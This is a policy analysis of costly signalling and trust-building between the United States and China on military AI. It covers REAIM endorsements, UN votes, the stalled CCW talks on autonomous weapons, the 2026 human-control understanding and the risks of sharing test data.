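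When Yoder and Haynes had volunteers play Kydd's game in a laboratory, players with benign aims identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as the theory predicts. But they cooperated much less often than it predicts, and low initial trust considerably reduced their cooperation. Governments have more time and better information than these players, but also more to lose from a mistake.

In Kydd's main historical case, Mikhail Gorbachev overcame mistrust in the late 1980s by withdrawing Soviet power from Europe in a series of dramatic and often one-sided steps that an expansionist leader would not have taken. Eventually even very suspicious observers believed him. Nobody has yet proposed anything on that scale for AI. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists smaller possibilities, using four categories from Quek's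 *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020).

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Examples for AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does afterwards | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in test facilities |
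| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools to account for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the cost | AI models that people can interpret more easily, work on standards, alternative design principles |

Tying hands is the least burdensome of these for a sincere state, which avoids the penalty by keeping its word. It works only if somebody will punish a breach, and outsiders would struggle even to identify a breach of the Political Declaration's testing clause. Voters may not care much either. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that the public is more likely to punish a leader for making concessions than for showing strength. He cites experiments in which leaders were punished less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or were not punished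 at all. The evidence is mixed, though. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite a survey experiment from which Takei concluded that such penalties can make assurances credible.

Sunk costs have a different weakness, which is that an opportunist may accept them too. A large test range is expensive, but an opportunist also wants boats that work and might well build the same range. If 90 percent of sincere states and 80 percent of opportunists built one, a rival's belief that the builder was sincere would rise from 0.5 to only 0.53. That is no better than the declaration, which cost nothing. Patell and Guest add that an aggressive state may gain more than a restrained one from being left in peace, and so be at least as willing to pay. Installment costs have the same problem. Chip accounting might still be worth having, mainly for what it would let a rival see.

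Reducible costs look the most promising. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready to fight. The shelters cost money now but save lives if war comes, so they are a better investment for a state that really is ready to fight. In his experiments, all four kinds of signal could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. Patell and Guest apply the idea to promises of restraint. A state could place assets in escrow, recover them if it kept its promise and forfeit them if it did not. They acknowledge that this lies well outside normal policy. Someone would also have to rule on whether the state had broken its promise, and nobody has that role under the existing texts on military AI.

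Many signals of restraint also harm the sincere states that send them. Yoder notes that a state which cuts its forces to reassure one rival becomes weaker against all the others. A navy that withdrew its autonomous boats from the shoal would face the same problem. If sincere states avoid strong signals for this reason, they can send only weak ones, which opportunists can copy with little sacrifice.

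Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use far more powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that good behaviour today may reveal little about a state that will soon face fewer constraints, which they call the power shift problem. In the two-round example, suppose that trust starts at 0.2 and that an opportunist's prize for racing alone in the main round rises from 4 to 6. The opportunist would then pass any trial worth less than 44 percent of the main stakes, while a sincere state would refuse any trial worth more than 29 percent, so no trial could tell them apart. Dominance over other powers is an extreme case, since it is a much larger prize than control of a shoal. Patell and Guest also think that reassurance becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure whether such dominance is possible or whether the United States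 would exploit it.

Yoder describes American views of China in similar terms. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order. But American observers knew that even a China with hostile aims would have behaved well while it was weaker, because good behaviour let it keep growing without opposition. They could not tell whether China's aims were hostile, so the United States hedged.

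A state's intentions can also change after a rival has read them correctly. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) notes that in 2025 President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI and replaced it with one on removing barriers to American leadership. A Chinese official who had taken the earlier order as a lasting sign of American caution would have been wrong within two years.

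### What Washington and Beijing have seen of each other

The leaders of all three major powers have described AI as something to win. Mishra and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", Xi Jinping's call for complete self-reliance, and Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes" to lead. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying of competition with China that "whoever wins AI wins." A government that believes this will put the payoff for holding back alone close to zero, and in the worked example that is when holding back requires the most trust.

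Events around the Shenzhen summit of November 2026 show the effect. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, with immediate effect (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Data centres abroad that serve companies in countries including China and Russia must now identify their end users. Exporters also need additional licences to sell chips to five countries where the department sees a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia. The rule closes a gap in the older controls, which kept the best chips out of China but let Chinese companies rent computing power elsewhere.

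On Tuesday, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that the restrictions ran counter to common understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said they departed from an "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. Neither ministry, as reported, identified the terms it accused Washington of breaking. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry had also objected to those sanctions a month earlier. When Trump and Xi met on Thursday and, by Bessent's account, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, Chinese officials had just accused Washington of departing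 from an earlier understanding.

A careful analyst in Beijing should probably have concluded little about American intentions from the chip rule, because the United States would have imposed it whether it only feared falling behind or hoped to dominate. But the rule did show that Washington was prepared to restrict its own companies' sales to stay ahead. The understanding on human involvement required neither president to give up anything comparable, so it was harder to believe than that week's message about competition.

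American officials are suspicious too. Tang reports that the rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. After the summit, AsiaOne reported, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He evidently regards the American lead as defensive. Jervis describes how such a view can lead to mistrust. A government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will take a rival's objections as proof of bad intent, as Secretary of State Dean Acheson did in 1949 when he told senators that only a guilty country would feel threatened by the NATO treaty.

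Bessent also insisted that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". This is possible in principle. Yoder allows that two states can bargain hard on one issue while reassuring each other on another, but only if each can tell which issue the other's behaviour concerns. That is difficult with AI. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that a state can cheaply turn a general-purpose civilian model to military use, which makes it harder for rivals to judge why the state built it.

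Each country gives the other grounds for this worry. Mishra and colleagues describe how China's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties its AI companies to the armed forces, and mention researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. Patell and Guest cite Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. They also quote research by Xiao showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power. A promise that covers only weapons will not much reassure a government that sees its rival's civilian AI as a military development.

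Bessent has called for the two countries to move "from opaque to more transparency", but openness carries different risks for each side. Fearon observes that a state may conceal its capabilities because revealing them would leave it vulnerable. Bessent estimates that China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, a Chinese planner has reason to think that transparency favours the stronger side. The United States might deter a rival by showing what its systems can do, whereas China might reveal where its own fall short. The United States also has a reason for secrecy, since disclosure could help China catch up. Each government can therefore refuse to share information for reasons unrelated to aggression, and the other cannot easily tell what those reasons are.

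### Whether measures for rivals need trust

One possible objection to this argument is that confidence-building measures are meant for governments that distrust each other. Washington and Moscow did not trust each other when they set up their hotline, and if such measures required trust, only governments that hardly needed them could use them.

The worked example partly supports this objection. Once early warning raises the value of restraint with a cheating partner to 1.5, a state will hold back even if it thinks there is only a 0.4 chance that its rival is sincere. It still thinks the rival is probably an opportunist, but it would lose less if that proved true. Jervis makes the same case for inspection, which can give warning if a rival stops being peaceful, though it cannot guarantee that the rival will stay peaceful. He also recommends breaking a large bargain into small ones, so that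 each side loses little if the other cheats. It remains an open question whether anyone could get timely warning about military software, as opposed to boats.

Fear of the technology can also take the place of trust. Suppose both governments believe that sending out untested boats will lose their owner one point through accidents, whatever the other side does. For a sincere state, racing alone is now worth 2 and racing together 1, and the threshold again falls to 1/3. If the loss is slightly more than a point, even an opportunist prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Both sides have some of this concern. Lonergan cites a 2021 position paper in which China recognised the danger of military AI deepening "strategic miscalculation". This is a good reason for the two sides to share what they know about how such systems fail, although a state that learns to prevent the accidents may lose its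 reason to wait.

The objection is much weaker for measures that consist of a rival's word, as most agreed measures on military AI do. Even a hotline helps only if the caller believes the answer. After the shooting at the shoal, the government that lost its boat might call and hear that the other boat had malfunctioned. If it had put the chance of an accident at 0.5, and thought a government that had ordered the shot would say the same thing nine times out of ten, the answer would raise its estimate only to 0.53. The explanation would be more convincing if the other government also ordered its remaining boats back to port, because a state that wanted the shoal would be reluctant to leave it. But a government whose boat really had malfunctioned might also hesitate to withdraw, for fear that its rival would move in.

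## Which states joined the declarations and why the major powers held back

A government gives up so little by signing a declaration on military AI that sincere and opportunistic governments alike would likely sign. In 2023 the United States and China both endorsed a declaration at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. By 2026 neither would endorse the newest declaration, and Russia had voted against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, military AI and AI in nuclear command. This opposition needs explaining because nobody could have enforced any of these texts.

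### The endorsements

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM and hosted its first two summits. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague in 2023, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A year later in Seoul, more than 60 countries endorsed the "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China.

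Support then fell at the A Coruña summit. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that only 35 of the 85 countries there signed *Pathways to Action* on the summit's last day, 5 February 2026. RSIS counted 40 endorsers three weeks later, and the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had 45 by July, but neither the United States nor China had joined.

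Twenty-eight of the 45 states on the Spanish list are European, not counting Turkey, Georgia and Armenia. Four are African and three are Latin American. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only endorsers with nuclear weapons.

China endorsed the Call to Action from the REAIM summit in The Hague, but it has never endorsed the US-led Political Declaration. People often confuse the REAIM texts with the Declaration and credit China with endorsing it. The mistake is easy to make because the United States launched the Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, during the summit. Waldersee's report makes a smaller error by conflating the Hague and Seoul texts and omitting China from the endorsers of both.

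According to Vergun's Pentagon news article, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, 47 states backed the Political Declaration in November 2023. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the declaration or reaffirmed it, and has not had to do either. Its other decisions suggest that it has lost interest. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI much like one the previous administration had supported, and in 2026 it declined to sign *Pathways to Action*, which covers much of the same material as the declaration.

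American forces may still do much of what the Declaration recommends, since a government could ignore the Declaration and keep the policies that preceded it. Vergun quotes Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's senior policy official, as saying that the Declaration built on more than a decade of American work on AI ethics and autonomous weapons.

### The votes at the United Nations

Every UN member can vote in the General Assembly, including governments that never attended a REAIM summit. The Assembly's resolutions on military AI are recommendations, and they mostly request reports and meetings. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each draft before the full Assembly does.

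The 2025 figures below are for the full General Assembly and come from the United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which names the states that opposed each text. The 2023 figures are for the First Committee and come from an earlier United Nations release. Where a state neither opposed a text nor abstained, the table lists it as "in favour or absent".

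| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | In favour or absent | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons (80/57), 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI (80/58), 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | In favour or absent | Against |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23), 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained | Against |

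Russia has consistently opposed UN resolutions on military AI. China has usually abstained, which lets it avoid both making a commitment and siding with the objectors. The United States changed its position. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States voted for the first resolution, 79/239, in 2024. A year later it voted against the second, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi.

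The two texts differed. The Dutch delegate who introduced the 2025 draft, which already had 63 co-sponsors, described three days of informal exchanges in Geneva as its main new element, according to UN Transcripts. That is a small addition to account for the United States changing its vote from yes to no. The United States also hardened its position on autonomous weapons over the same period and stopped endorsing REAIM texts, so the change of president in January 2025 probably explains more than the change of wording.

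The Assembly gave the Geneva exchanges, planned for June 2026, a limited mandate that would not have committed states to anything, even if the meeting had succeeded. Delegates were to share views on the UN secretary-general's report and on possible next steps, and the UN's disarmament office was to summarise the discussion for the Assembly that autumn.

Support for the yearly resolution on autonomous weapons has hardly changed. It received 164 votes in 2023, and the First Committee passed it with 161 in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024) and 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In autumn 2026 the number was 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Despite four years of large majorities, Russia has not come to support the resolution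 and the United States has stopped supporting it.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

An Assembly vote cannot create a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2014 governments have discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot be aimed accurately enough. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this rule.

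In 2023 the parties to the CCW told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" but did not decide whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair produced a text and revised it from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 states ready to negotiate on the basis of that text at the end of 2025. By early September 2026 there were 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

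On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group worked by consensus, so Russia and the United States must have let the definition through. Talks on cyberspace had stalled over definitions. The governments in the expert group agreed on one, but then disagreed about whether to take on duties.

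They had to settle that at the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, and that delegates met informally all week without adopting an agenda. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push for states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relies on Guardian reporting.

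On 21 November, after all-night talks, the conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused the word "negotiate". Rauf adds that Russia also insisted on removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blame the United States.

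Dropping the word "negotiate" matters because a mandate to negotiate would have pointed towards a treaty. States can "elaborate" almost anything, including another set of voluntary principles, and a single objector can still block its adoption. Rauf expects governments that want binding rules to consider negotiating outside the CCW if it stays blocked, as an earlier group did to ban cluster munitions through the Oslo Process. They could probably write a stronger text that way, but the states whose autonomous weapons worry them most would not take part.

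### The reasons the governments gave

The American delegation explained its 2025 vote on military AI by warning of "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. It was objecting to only three days of talks, but supporters of soft agreements often defend them as steps toward firmer ones. A government that does not want the later rules therefore has a reason to refuse the first meeting.

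Klare connects the vote with President Trump's talk of a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and with the technology industry's complaints about international controls. Both would give Washington a reason to avoid rules even if it were sure that China would obey them. Mistrust adds another reason, because a country that is ahead and slows down to follow a rule has to trust the country behind it to slow down too.

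China's official statement at A Coruña sounded much friendlier to rules. *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the foreign ministry's account of remarks by Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation. Li urged states to keep weapons under human control, support the UN and "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", which was presumably aimed at Washington. He also said that China would continue "military intelligentization", its term for building AI into its armed forces, but would not enter an arms race. The account gives no reason for China's decision not to sign.

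Jin Liang, a reporter for the newspaper Beijing Daily, offered an explanation for why China held back, though he was not speaking for the government. He wrote that China had doubts about the vague wording of principles such as "responsible use". He said it also objected that the text did nothing to offset the advantage of countries that had developed the technology early, and so might lock in Western dominance. China was catching up quickly, Jin wrote, and needed room to develop and deploy its own military AI.

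These complaints do not fit together very well, because a text too vague to restrict anyone much could hardly have kept China from catching up. In 2023 China had also endorsed the Call to Action, which was no more binding. China may have feared accusations more than restrictions, which would reconcile the two complaints. If nobody has defined "responsible use", the countries with the most influence over the discussion can decide who has failed at it. This risk is greatest for a state that expects others to judge it unfairly.

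Jin explained the American refusal differently. He thought the United States wanted to keep its lead, write rules only with its allies and preserve room for "gray-zone" operations, meaning hostile acts short of war. Both countries stayed out on the same day, but he attributed China's decision to protecting its sovereignty and the American one to preserving dominance, and an American writer could easily have reversed those motives.

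He acknowledged that the major powers shared some reasons for holding back. Military AI is secret and hard to verify, so each side would worry that the other was cheating, and neither saw much value in signing non-binding principles. This last point is awkward for those who defend voluntary texts as easy first steps, because weakening a promise makes it easier to join but also reduces the benefit of joining.

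Russia's reasons are harder to find in its own statements, so its choice of forum is the best guide to them. It seems to prefer the CCW because it has a veto there. In the Assembly, where it has no veto, it lost all three of the 2025 votes by more than 100. Russia takes the CCW seriously enough to have spoken more often than any other country at the expert group's March 2026 session, by Automated Decision Research's count. One defence of its preference is that a single forum of weapons specialists will do better than several overlapping ones, as the record on cyber operations suggests. But Russia also kept the CCW's own conference from opening normally and then refused to let it negotiate.

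Russia is willing to use the Assembly for other AI questions. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future that was not dictated by certain countries and corporations, as Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported. The draft left out military uses of AI. Russia therefore wants the UN to have a say over AI in general, where American companies lead, but keeps military AI in a forum where it can block decisions.

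Many smaller powers hesitated too. Delegates in A Coruña told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about where those relations were heading, had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions Trump's interest in annexing Greenland, the war in Ukraine and quarrels over the regulation of technology companies. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, are missing from the Spanish list. They may have been unwilling to sign something Washington had just turned down, which would fit this explanation, but they may have had other reasons.

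The text itself may also have deterred some governments. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even ones that were not legally binding. Jin, by contrast, complained about vagueness. The totals don't show how many endorsers Spain lost because the text was more specific and how many it lost because of the political climate, since both changed between 2024 and 2026. The summit also took place several months late, which RSIS thinks reduced its momentum.

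The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but not wanting to be the only ones to accept them. His description is closer to a stag hunt, since these governments would accept limits if they could count on the others to do the same. His own government signed *Pathways to Action*. It did not have to trust Russia to hold back too, because the document would not have restrained the Dutch armed forces in any way that Russia could exploit.

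### Human control, from 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have found one point of agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese accounts of the meeting were similar enough to show that the two sides had discussed the same thing, although neither defined "control".

A year later the General Assembly voted on a similar idea. In resolution 80/23 it demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until such weapons no longer exist. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. RSIS points out that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

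Biden and Xi may still have been sincere, because they had spoken only about the decision to use a weapon, while command, control and communications also include the radars that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders. A government could want a person to make the final decision and still want software to sort the radar data. The resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which nuclear-armed states tend to dislike. But RSIS offers a simpler explanation, that these states do not want anyone else setting conditions on their arsenals. In September 2025, a commission of experts set up through REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, but *Pathways to Action* left that out.

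The next statement came after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on television the following day, and AsiaOne quotes him at some length. He put the agreement in several ways, using "SI" (super intelligence) for AI:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions"
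- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different rules. If the patrol boat at the shoal fires on its own judgment, its owner has broken the rule in Bessent's first wording, because the decision to fire is a military decision made by AI. Under the last wording, the owner has probably done nothing wrong, because a routine patrol is not a major operation and an officer sent the boat out. Under the middle wording, the answer depends on whether sinking a small uncrewed boat is a major action, and the two governments at the shoal would likely disagree about that.

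The presidents can hardly have meant the broadest version. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew might not react in time. If humans had to take part in every such decision, both navies would have to switch those guns to manual. The narrowest version is more plausible, but it would require little of either side, since no government is known to be planning to let software start a war by itself. A useful agreement would fall somewhere between the two, and Bessent gave no indication of where in his remarks.

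Beijing does not appear to have published a matching account. The nearest Chinese wording is Li's statement in A Coruña nine months earlier that "relevant weapon systems" should always remain under human control. "Control" is stronger than Bessent's "involved", because a person can be involved in a decision without being able to stop it. But "relevant" lets China choose which weapons it means, and Li was referring to weapons, while Bessent was referring to decisions and operations. A system that recommends targets to an officer is not obviously a weapon, although it may influence what the officer does more than the missile does. Chinese and American officials could each keep to their own version and still accuse the other side of breaking the agreement.

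AsiaOne also mentions "other safeguards" in the agreement without describing them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, which gave them an early chance to write a common text. They also had a more practical AI matter to discuss, because their governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for incidents.

### What an endorsement measures

RSIS treats endorsements as a measure of how far states are willing to accept limits on military AI, but other factors affect them too. The United States went from endorsing REAIM texts to refusing them after an election, and some governments in A Coruña were thinking about Washington at least as much as about AI. An endorsement may also reflect how little a country has at stake, since a state with no autonomous weapons gives up nothing by promising to test them properly.

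Support has tended to shrink as governments have been asked to commit to more. In 2025, 167 states voted for three days of talks on military AI, but only 45 had endorsed the voluntary measures in *Pathways to Action* by the following July. Some of the difference is procedural, because every UN member gets a vote and only 85 countries went to A Coruña. Even so, if every endorser attended, 40 of those 85 had still not endorsed the text five months later.

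There seems to be no public example of a military changing how it tests, buys or uses AI because its government endorsed a declaration. The United States, the endorser with the best-documented policies, already had rules on autonomy in weapons and based the Political Declaration on them. Ukraine endorsed *Pathways to Action* during a war in which drones have caused most of the year's casualties, according to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The text does not rule out drones, so Ukraine broke no promise by using them.

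The lack of an example is not strong evidence that the declarations have had no effect. Three years is a short time in military procurement, and a ministry that tightened its testing rules after signing might well keep the new rules secret. An official might also have used the Declaration to win an argument inside the ministry that was never made public. To detect an effect, researchers would need to know a military's rules before and after it signed, and compare them with those of a similar state that did not sign. The endorsers of the Political Declaration promised to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, so some of them could supply their side of that comparison at any time.

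## Sharing data about military AI systems

The endorsers of the Political Declaration never listed what "appropriate information" might include, and many kinds of information could qualify. A government can publish a general policy on military AI at almost no risk, but a rival that obtained the software from that government's patrol boats could practise against a copy. The table lists kinds of information from least to most sensitive.

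| Information | What a rival would learn | What it could exploit | Whether it could spot a false return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and doctrine | Who approves weapons, and what the rules ask of commanders | Little, unless the policy is specific | Only if the state openly acts against it |
| Weapons-review procedures | What military lawyers check, and when | Almost nothing | Hardly ever, since the reviews stay secret |
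| Test and evaluation methods | How thoroughly the military looks for faults | Conditions it never tests; ideas for the rival's own weapons | It could judge the method, but not whether anyone follows it |
| Accident reports | What failed, and in what conditions | A recipe for causing the failure again | Partly, if its own forces saw the event |
| Evaluation results | How well a system works, and where it is weak | The weak spots | Rarely, unless it could repeat the tests |
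| Datasets and models | How the system behaves | Tricks rehearsed on the copy | It could test the copy, but not confirm that the fielded version is the same |

Rivals can exploit a policy if it is specific. If a navy announces that its boats fire only when fired upon, a rival knows that it can block them or tow them away without being shot at. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is more general. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. China can learn from it which officials must approve these weapons, but not what they have approved. Similarly, a published weapons-review procedure might show that navy lawyers ask how often a boat mistakes fishing vessels for warships, without giving the answer.

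Test methods can reveal a system's likely weaknesses by showing which conditions are left out. Suppose the navy whose boat fired at the shoal had published its trial plan beforehand. An expert might have noticed that nearly all the trials were to take place in open sea. A friendly expert could have warned the navy of trouble near reefs, but a hostile one would have known where to send a boat to draw fire. Neither could have told from the plan whether the navy actually held the trials.

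Accident reports can help other navies prevent another shooting, but they can also help a hostile government cause one. If a state reports that its autonomous boat fired on another navy's boat because of jamming combined with a fast approach in shallow water, other navies can keep their distance, but a government looking for a pretext can recreate those conditions to make the boat fire again. Governments routinely publish investigations into civil air crashes, but rivals seldom stand to gain from another crash. The navy that lost its boat can partly check the accident report against its own footage. It could detect a false time, position or sequence of events, but not a false account of what happened inside the software.

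Sharing evaluation results and models would do the most to reassure a rival, but it would also help the rival most in a fight. If a navy learned that a rival's boat recognises 99 percent of warships in clear weather but only 80 percent in fog, it would plan to attack in fog. If it had the model itself, it could test thousands of paint schemes and manoeuvres until it found one that the model failed to recognise. Receiving data is also risky, because a hostile state could plant errors in a dataset before sharing it.

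Governments may need data about one another's military AI systems more than they used to. CNAS warns that as military power depends more on software and less on hardware, governments may find it harder to judge one another's strength and so be more likely to miscalculate. It adds that AI could also improve intelligence gathering enough to make miscalculation less likely.

### The testing dilemma

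Sharing test methods looks like the best compromise, because it shows something about how careful a military is without revealing its weapons. But it poses the dilemma that CNAS raises, because a rival that learns to test well will have boats that shoot fewer bystanders and also hit more targets.

An example with invented numbers shows when sharing is still worthwhile. Boats from the two navies meet 100 times a year, and the rival's poorly tested boats wrongly open fire in one encounter in 200. If one such shooting in 20 leads to war, the risk of an accidental war is 2.5 percent a year. If the risk of a deliberate war is 1 percent a year and either kind of war does 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 3.5 units a year.

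If the first navy teaches its rival to test properly, wrongful shootings fall by nine-tenths, which cuts the risk of accidental war to 0.25 percent. The rival's boats also fight better, which raises the first navy's loss in any war to 125. Its expected loss still falls, to about 1.6. Sharing remains worthwhile unless the risk of deliberate war is above 8.75 percent a year.

The result changes if the rival's boats were already reliable. Suppose they wrongly fire in one encounter out of 2,000 and better testing halves that rate, while again raising the losses from a war to 125. The risk of accidental war falls only from 0.25 to 0.125 percent, and expected losses rise from 1.25 to 1.4. The first navy should then keep its methods to itself. Sharing therefore helps most when it covers basic testing practice and the rival is careless. The example assumes that better boats would not make the rival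 more willing to start a war, which a cautious planner might not accept.

CNAS suggests that a state could limit the danger of sharing data by describing how its testing bureaucracy works while withholding technical details. That would protect its methods, but it would not show a rival how to find faults. CNAS also proposes international testing standards, which it concedes are "not enforceable or verifiable". It expects them to serve mainly as a reference point for like-minded states, which are not the states most likely to confront each other.

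Shoker and colleagues argue that states can cooperate on the safety of foundation models without giving away their research on performance, because the two are separate lines of research. For example, a model's ability to answer questions about nuclear physics is a capability, while preventing it from explaining how to build a bomb is a safety measure. Because of this separation, commercial laboratories often publish their safety research.

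Safety is harder to separate from capability in weapons. Training a boat to tell a fishing vessel from an attack craft makes it both safer and more dangerous to its enemies. Some features improve safety without adding capability, such as a device that makes a boat stop and drift when it loses contact with its operators. The coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s are a precedent, since they make unauthorised use less likely without making the bomb more powerful. American officials spoke about them publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. States could start with features of this sort, although they would not have improved how the second boat assessed an unfamiliar contact.

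### What happened to older reporting systems

Governments have shared voluntary reports on sensitive military matters for decades. The closest precedent for AI is probably the Biological Weapons Convention, because biology, like software, has both civilian and military uses and is hard to inspect from outside. The convention dates from 1972 and has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual reports on matters such as their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, in order to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". In 1991 they added biodefence programmes and any past offensive programmes. A member that sends nothing, or sends something false, faces no set penalty.

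The number of annual returns was low at first and took 36 years to pass 100. CBW Events (2025), a reporting service that follows the convention's meetings, counted 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024, or about six in ten members. *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a United Nations transcript of a meeting in Geneva, records 102 returns by mid-August 2025, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier. Sixty-three members had reported in each of the previous six years. The number that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35.

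Practical help contributed a good deal to the improvement. The convention's small support unit held 55 training events between 2022 and 2025, built an online platform and offered to help with forms. Its head told the Geneva meeting that many national officials lacked the legal authority to demand information from other parts of their own government, and others lacked staff or time. A missing return is therefore hard to interpret, because the state may be hiding a secret programme or its officials may simply be overworked.

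At a 2024 workshop, the support unit asked about 60 of the officials responsible for the returns whether they looked at those of other countries. Only 7 percent said they did so regularly, and 29 percent said they never did. Members let only other governments see 65 percent of the 2025 returns, so outside researchers could not check them. Shearer, Potter and colleagues list low participation, a lack of analysis, and doubts about completeness and accuracy among the system's weaknesses in *BWC confidence building measures*.

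In the worst failure, the Soviet Union took part from 1987 while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which it left out of its returns. Western governments learned how big the programme was from a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia acknowledged an offensive programme in its 1992 return. The United States also left out some biodefence projects, including work on a copy of a Soviet bomblet, which American journalists revealed in 2001. American officials have long complained that China's returns have never included an offensive programme that they believe it once had, and China denies having had one. The head of the support unit said in 2025 that the returns were not designed for assessing compliance.

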